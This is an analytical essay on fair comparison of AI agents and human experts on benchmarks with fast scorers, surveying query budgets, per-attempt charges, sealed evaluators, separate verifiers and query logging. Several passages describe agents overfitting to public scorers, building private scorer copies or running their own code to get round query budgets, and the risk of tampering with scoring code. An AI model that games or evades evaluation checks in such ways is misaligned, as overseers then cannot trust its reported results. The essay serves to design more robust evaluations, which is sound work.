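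- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars per run. The benchmark's author estimates that a person would need a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars.
- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but several models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to do better.
- On PaperBench, where participants reproduce research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as many hours.

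The post argues that agents would look even better if they were compared with people by total cost. In the invented runs, this is true of the single agent, which loses to the engineer over eight hours but wins easily on a $40 budget.

Of the two versions of "adequate" labour, stopping the agent once it has cost as much as a person is fairer than letting it work until it stops improving. The experts on RE-Bench had to stop after eight hours, even though they were generally still making progress. The cost limit treats both sides alike as long as it includes all the computing. This matters most for machine-learning experiments, where every extra attempt can use expensive graphics chips.

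It is also unclear how much agents would gain from a larger budget. A commenter on the post expected the returns from keeping the best of many attempts to be logarithmic at most, so that going from $10 to $100 would help no more than going from $1 to $10. joelbkr and the co-author say they do not know where the limits are, but they expect large budgets to help most with software projects that can be split up and with experiments that reward trying many cheap options. A fast scorer also helps most with experiments of this kind.

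### Which comparison fits which claim

No single comparison is fair for every purpose, because people use these results to support different claims.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a better result by a deadline | Equal hours, with the cost and the number of copies stated |
| The agent gets a better result for the money | Equal total cost, at several budgets |
| The agent makes better use of each score | Equal queries, with a limit that both sides know in advance |
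| A person still adds something to the agent | The agent alone against a person who uses it, in equal hours |
| The agent does better research when nobody can score it quickly | No scorer for either side, and blind review of both results |

Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on RE-Bench is good evidence that an agent can match what an average expert achieves in a working day on a task with a fast scorer. But it is weak evidence that the agent had better ideas, because the agent may have tested many more of them. The CO-Bench result supports a similar claim for a half-hour deadline, and the gap between the model's results with one answer and with repeated revision shows how much it depended on its scores.

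Research managers deciding whether to replace an expert with an agent need more than one of these comparisons. An expert may spend much of the day improving things that a program can score, and comparisons at equal hours or equal cost are reasonable guides to that work. For the time the expert spends deciding what to work on, METR's ratings of test designs are more relevant than any RE-Bench result, though they cover far fewer tasks.

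## Benchmark designs that respond to the problem

Most of these comparisons are possible only if a benchmark's developers planned for them. Some developers limit the number of queries or penalize each one. Others allow unlimited queries but decide the result with data or code that participants cannot access during the run.

### Fixed numbers of attempts

The most direct way to remove the agent's advantage is to limit how many times it can query the scoring function. Huai and colleagues gave agents and conventional search programs five attempts each to improve the settings of a machine-learning experiment, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference in their scores. On a scale where 0 is the starting result and 1 is the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407, the best of the three conventional methods averaged 0.018, and random search averaged −0.034.

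The agents may have done better partly because they had more information. They could read the task description and the logs, while the conventional methods had only the earlier settings and their scores. Conventional methods also usually need many results before they can predict good settings. A budget of five attempts therefore measures how well each method starts a search, and the ranking might change after 500.

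Participants can only pick values from a fixed list, and the benchmark's own software runs every experiment, so an agent cannot exceed the budget of five experiments.

A looser limit may have little effect. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care by contacting insurers, clinics and suppliers. It allows 150 actions per case to prevent brute force. The actions return information instead of a score, so the limit is not strictly a query budget. Of the 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, only 219 reached the limit, and in 744 the agent declared the case finished too early. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54 per cent of its runs, while none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs reached the limit. The paper did not test other limits, and it had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether 150 actions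 would be generous for a person.

*DetourBench* (2026), in which agents must look up certain resources before they make a decision, has a much tighter limit. An agent gets 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route needs, so a task that needs at least 12 steps allows 18. Of 99 failed runs, 95 used up the limit. Only 7.6 per cent of the steps in failed runs were repeats or errors, so some of these agents may have been searching sensibly when they ran out of steps. The developers did not vary the multiplier, so it is hard to tell whether runs failed because of poor searching or the tight limit.

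### When an agent can build its own scorer

A query budget's main weakness is that it limits only use of the official scorer. An agent that can write a rough copy of the scorer can hill-climb on the copy without using official queries, and save those for its most promising versions.

The value of an agent's copy of the scoring function depends on how well it predicts the official score. Suppose both scores are normally distributed with correlation r, and the agent writes 300 versions and submits only the one that scores highest on its copy. That version's score on the copy is, on average, 2.88 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected official score is 2.88r standard deviations above the mean.

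| Correlation between copy and official scorer (r) | Expected official score of the version ranked first, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 |
| 0.7 | 2.02 |
| 0.44 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |

The best of six versions submitted without a copy of the scoring function would score 1.27 on average. Once the correlation between the copy's scores and the official scores passes about 0.44, one official query on the version the copy scores highest gains more than six queries made without the copy. At a correlation of 0.9, an agent limited to one official query would still get nine-tenths of the gain from 300.

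When a task is scored on running time, a timer on the agent's own machine is a nearly perfect copy of the scorer. Data that the agent sets aside from a training set gives a somewhat noisier copy. An agent is much less able to approximate a laboratory experiment or a panel of experts, so a limit on queries to those scorers restricts it far more.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with measured results. Its test grid has 46 branches, such as power lines, and the task is to find the 20 pairs whose joint failure would do the most damage. A participant can check only 80 of the 1,035 pairs exactly, but can see some approximate rankings without using up any checks. One ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the two branches are in normal operation, and another by the estimated strain on the rest of the grid after both fail. The table compares simple programs that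 each used all 80 checks.

| How the program chose its 80 pairs | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| By how well connected the ends of the branches are | 0% |
| By estimated strain after the failure | 8% |
| By load in normal operation | 52% |

A program that checked pairs at random would need about 540 checks to find 52 per cent of the worst ones. The load ranking therefore saved about 460 checks, while the estimate of strain saved almost none. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, had the same free rankings but found 30 per cent, fewer than a fixed rule that relied on the load ranking.

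An agent that could run its own code might bypass the budget. The exact check is a standard calculation on grid data, so the agent could program it and test all 1,035 pairs. Mylonas and colleagues prevent this by restricting the language models to six commands. This makes the budget effective, but it also makes the task less like an engineer's normal work.

In *RSI-PDEbench*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that deliberately uses a rough scorer. The agent receives 256 measurements of a physical process and must identify which equation from a known list governs it, then write a program that solves that equation. It may submit 30 programs for official validation in each of three groups of problems. Before submitting any, it inserts an estimated solution into each candidate equation and measures how far apart the two sides are. This check uses no submissions and narrows the list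 to five equations.

Averaged over four language models, this agent had a pass rate on hidden cases 3 to 20 per cent higher than ordinary coding harnesses, depending on the setting, and made 47 per cent fewer model calls. It also kept notes and revised its own instructions, so the gain does not come only from the free check.

### Charges and waiting times

A benchmark can also lower the result a little for every attempt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of puzzle games without instructions, does this for moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a moves, the agent earns

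min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that needs twice as many moves as people earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. But the organisers stop an agent at five times the human count, when it can earn at most 4 per cent for the level.

The human baseline is unusually well suited to this purpose because people and agents are both measured in moves, and neither can gain by trying many moves quickly. To set the baseline, the developers counted the moves of ten members of the public playing each game for the first time. For each level, they rank the people who finished by number of moves and take the upper median, such as the third best of five.

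However, thinking and tool calls do not count as moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that works out how a level behaves, writes a search program in Python and then plays a whole route at once. Any routes that the program tries and rejects are left out of the move count. In one run on the 25 public games, the agent cleared 143 of 183 levels, and on those levels its median number of moves was 0.77 times the human baseline.

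*ARC-AGI-3* treats planning as part of intelligence, so an agent that plans in its own simulation is within both the rules and the purpose of the benchmark. People also plan before they move, but they cannot work through thousands of routes in a few seconds. Counting actions in the game therefore doesn't remove the agent's speed advantage, because the agent can still use it in the simulation.

A charge for each attempt makes the most sense when attempts are expensive in real life, such as laboratory experiments or changes to a system that customers are using. It suits the invented delivery program less well because each test takes only seconds.

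A mandatory wait of five minutes between submissions, as in AtCoder's 2026 final, limits a participant to about 120 official scores in ten hours. This slows down an agent that needs one minute per version but hardly affects a person who needs 15. A waiting time has the same weakness as a budget, though.

### Separate verifiers

A benchmark can address overfitting without limiting queries by deciding the result on new inputs. In *Accelerate Bench*, agents can call a public test as often as they like for eight hours. The test rebuilds the program, runs it, usually on two inputs, and returns its running time or the step that failed. Afterwards, a private verifier rebuilds the final program and times it, usually on four inputs. In most tasks, some of these are new to the agent, and they are often larger than the public ones.

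With a separate verifier, a trick that works only on the public inputs gains little, but the agent keeps every real improvement, however many tests it took. The verifier can therefore make a fast agent's lead more trustworthy without making it smaller. The Ladder and the reusable holdout also protect against overfitting, but by restricting what each score reveals.

The developers tried to fool their verifier on two tasks. It accepted every valid program and rejected all eight invalid ones, including four that had passed tests of the component they changed. But the new inputs are of the same kind as the public ones, so agents can still exploit features shared by all the inputs. In one task, for example, the equations have a special structure that allows a shortcut. The developers accept such shortcuts, but the speed-up might not carry over to other equations.

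### Sealed evaluators and a final choice

A sealed evaluator runs the scorer where the agent cannot reach it, which protects the answers and the scoring code from tampering. Mylonas and colleagues describe a sealed version of their benchmark, but the software they published is an open version. The open version may calculate the correct answers on the user's machine, although the agent sees only the output of its tools.

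*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a sealed evaluator. Each task gives the agent the published code behind a computer-science paper, with the paper's main contribution deleted, and asks the agent to replace it with something better. The agent and the evaluator run in separate sandboxes. For five hours, the agent can submit as many changes as it likes, and it receives a development score for each. It cannot reach the internet to download the original code, and it never sees the final test cases.

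This setup costs more to run, because the organisers must provide hardware for every submission. It also prevents participants from checking the scorer for mistakes. And since development scores are unlimited, an agent can still hill-climb on them.

Mang and colleagues therefore also require the agent to choose one final submission, and only that one counts. This removes the advantage an agent gets when the best of its k submissions is counted. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how much the choice of submission matters. They ran agents for 24 hours on 14 of the old Kaggle contests in MLE-bench and calculated two medal rates, one using the submission with the best validation score according to the agent and the other using the submission with the best hidden test score.

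| Setup | Medal rate, agent's choice | Medal rate, best test score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Three agents on the same machine | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Without messages, three agents did slightly better than one, but the differences are within the margin of error. Their best submission beat 71.8 per cent of human contestants, compared with 69.3 per cent for a single agent, and the submission they chose themselves beat 67.8 per cent, compared with 66.5. The gap between the best and the chosen submission is more informative, and with messages it reached almost 20 percentage points. Keeping the best test score hides such poor choices, so a benchmark that requires a final choice also tests whether the agent can recognise its best work.

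### Thresholds on several measures

Unlimited queries make it easy to raise one number at the expense of everything else. *FrontierCS 2* tries to prevent this by requiring a final submission to meet a threshold, set from the original researchers' code, on every measure and every hidden test case. In one video-generation task, the program must take at most 96 per cent of the original's time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits. Most runs were faster on every clip, but no run met all the limits on image quality, so none passed.

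The rule also makes lucky passes less likely. Suppose each version has a 20 per cent chance of meeting any one threshold by luck, and the agent can see which of its 58 versions pass. With one threshold, at least one version is almost certain to pass. With five independent thresholds, each version has a 0.03 per cent chance of meeting all five, and the chance that any of the 58 passes is about 2 per cent. Real measures are rarely independent, so the protection is weaker in practice.

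The results of Mang and colleagues suggest that the requirement matters, because most runs that beat the original code on a combined score still missed at least one threshold. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 58 per cent of its runs, and no agent passed on 16 of the 48 tasks.

Thresholds protect only the qualities that are measured. In a circuit design task, the highest-scoring submission was also the largest of those that passed, because size was not part of the score. A pass also does not show how large an improvement is. In another task, one agent cut the data sent in each database lookup by far more than any other agent did, but its pass counted the same as theirs.

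*FrontierCS 2* uses the researchers' published code as its human baseline. An agent passes if it beats that code within five hours, with no limit on how many development scores it can get. The researchers did not work under the five-hour limit, so the comparison is not an equal-time one.

### Search tools for people

Benchmark developers could also keep the agent's access unlimited and help people iterate faster. A programmer with a script that tries hundreds of settings overnight comes closer to the agent's iteration rate. RE-Bench and CO-Bench already allow scripts, but neither measured how much they helped.

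The drawback of giving people a search tool is that the human baseline then depends on the tool and on how well they know it. Researchers could test the tool's effect directly by giving it to half of a group of experts and comparing both halves with the agent. If the tool closed most of the gap, much of the agent's lead would come from automation that people can also use.

A cheaper check, which needs no human participants, is to run a simple search program with the same number of queries as the agent, as Huai and colleagues did. If the simple program does about as well as the agent, the number of scored attempts may explain most of the agent's result.

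### Logging and plotting queries

A benchmark that keeps unlimited scoring can still publish how often each participant called the scorer. NatureBench, a set of scientific research tasks, lets agents call the scorer any number of times and keeps the best score. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three harnesses on it for eight hours per task and counted the calls.

| Scorer calls per run | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
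|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Median | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| Upper quartile | 36 | 96 | 18 |

They warn that the scoring rule rewards the number of graded attempts and may put MLEvolve at a disadvantage. The call counts show that the harnesses had different numbers of graded attempts, but readers can't use them to correct the result, because nobody knows how MLEvolve would have done with twice as many calls. The quartiles also show that Malena and AiScientist had similar counts at the median but not in their busiest runs.

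A log needs a rule about what counts as a query. Lu and colleagues count a validation submission as soon as its evaluation starts. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) allows 60 submissions to a program that predicts protein structures, but doesn't count invalid inputs or failed predictions. Excluding errors avoids penalizing a participant for a typing mistake, but it also lets an agent check whether an input is valid without using up a query. In the invented task, 14 of the agent's 58 queries returned errors, so its total would be 58 if errors count and 44 if they don't.

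A count of official queries also leaves out local tests. An agent's harness can record these, since every command passes through it. *Accelerate Bench* used a language model to label each action in 480 runs, including whether it was a test. Recording people's local tests is more intrusive and would probably require software on their computers.

With such logs, researchers can plot the score against the number of queries, as well as against time and money. Lu and colleagues plot their agents' progress by submission number, which compares agents after the same number of submissions regardless of their speed. Mang and colleagues plot theirs against cost, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead at the largest. Like any limit applied after the fact, such curves may understate what agents could do if they planned for the limit.

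The unit used to measure cost can change which agents look best. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares agents by accuracy and cost, and identifies models whose accuracy no cheaper option matches. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on only one benchmark when cost was measured in dollars, but on three of eight when it was measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Plotting accuracy against queries could change the order again. Small differences on such plots also need to be checked with repeated runs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 steps from one of these best-value agents to the next on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and found that 27 were too uncertain to resolve statistically.

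### Separate tracks and disclosure columns

Some differences are too large to handle with an extra number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs *ARC-AGI-3*, keeps two leaderboards. On the official one, every model gets the same short instructions and no tools. The community one accepts any harness, and participants report their own scores. Keeping them separate makes sense because a harness can greatly change a model's score. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one, though on another game it scored 0.0 per cent both ways.

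Separate tracks make each ranking easier to interpret, but they split the participants into smaller groups, and someone has to decide where borderline cases belong. A disclosure column keeps everyone in one table and shows the difference beside the score. *VISTA* (2026) similarly reports an agent's total moves next to its *ARC-AGI-3* score, so readers can distinguish runs that earn the same score with different numbers of moves.

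The MLE-bench dispute showed that a column based on self-reports can penalise honest participants. A query count from the organisers' server avoids this problem for official scores. For local scoring, readers would still have to trust the participant or inspect the full record of the run.

### What published guidance asks for

Guidance on human baselines covers this problem only indirectly. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, researchers should report the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A large gap in scored attempts would be one such difference, but the standard does not specifically list the number of attempts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting scheme, includes items on held-out data,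 baselines and ways to game a test. These would cover a scorer that agents can exploit, but not necessarily one that they use more often than people do.

Researchers who check reporting practices have not looked at the number of attempts either. The audit in *HumanVQA* recorded 14 fields for each benchmark, including time limits and screen details, but not how many tries people had. This omission is reasonable for questions about images, which people normally answer once. In a benchmark with unlimited scoring, the same fields would miss the main difference between agents and people.

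Guidance on the cost of agents comes closer to addressing the problem. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues, argues that researchers should control for cost when they compare agents, and plots accuracy against dollars and running time. *DeltaSelect* (2026) cites it for showing that repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agent designs, a form of the same problem. But dollars are a poor substitute for query counts, because an agent can spend $10 on one long chain of reasoning or on hundreds of quick tests, and only the tests give it more scores to learn from.

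A report could close this gap with one line per side giving the hours worked, the number of copies, the official queries, and the local tests if anyone recorded them.

### Which design answers which question

The table shows what each design is good for and how far researchers have tested it. A design can be in regular use even if no experiment has compared results with and without it.

| Design | Question it helps to answer | Evidence |
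|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Who gets the most from a fixed number of scores? | Tested: OpenAI compared 50 and 10,000 submissions per problem at the 2024 IOI |
| Charge per attempt | Who needs the fewest tries? | In use in *ARC-AGI-3*, with no uncharged comparison |
| Waiting time | Who does best when official scores come slowly? | In use at AtCoder, but not tested |
| Separate verifier | Do the gains hold on new inputs? | Tested: Toledo and colleagues compared validation and test results over time |
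| Sealed evaluator | Can the agent succeed without access to the answers or the scoring code? | Partly tested: Hambardzumyan and colleagues hid the scoring but changed other things too |
| One final choice | Can the agent recognise its best solution? | Tested by Brilliantov and colleagues |
| Several thresholds | Is the solution good on every measure? | Tested: Mang and colleagues compared passes with combined scores |
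| Search tools for people | Does the agent still win when people can automate their search? | Allowed in RE-Bench and CO-Bench; the comparison with and without tools is only a proposal |
| Query counts beside scores | Did one side have many more chances? | Published by Brilliantov and colleagues for three agent harnesses; only a proposal for people and agents together |
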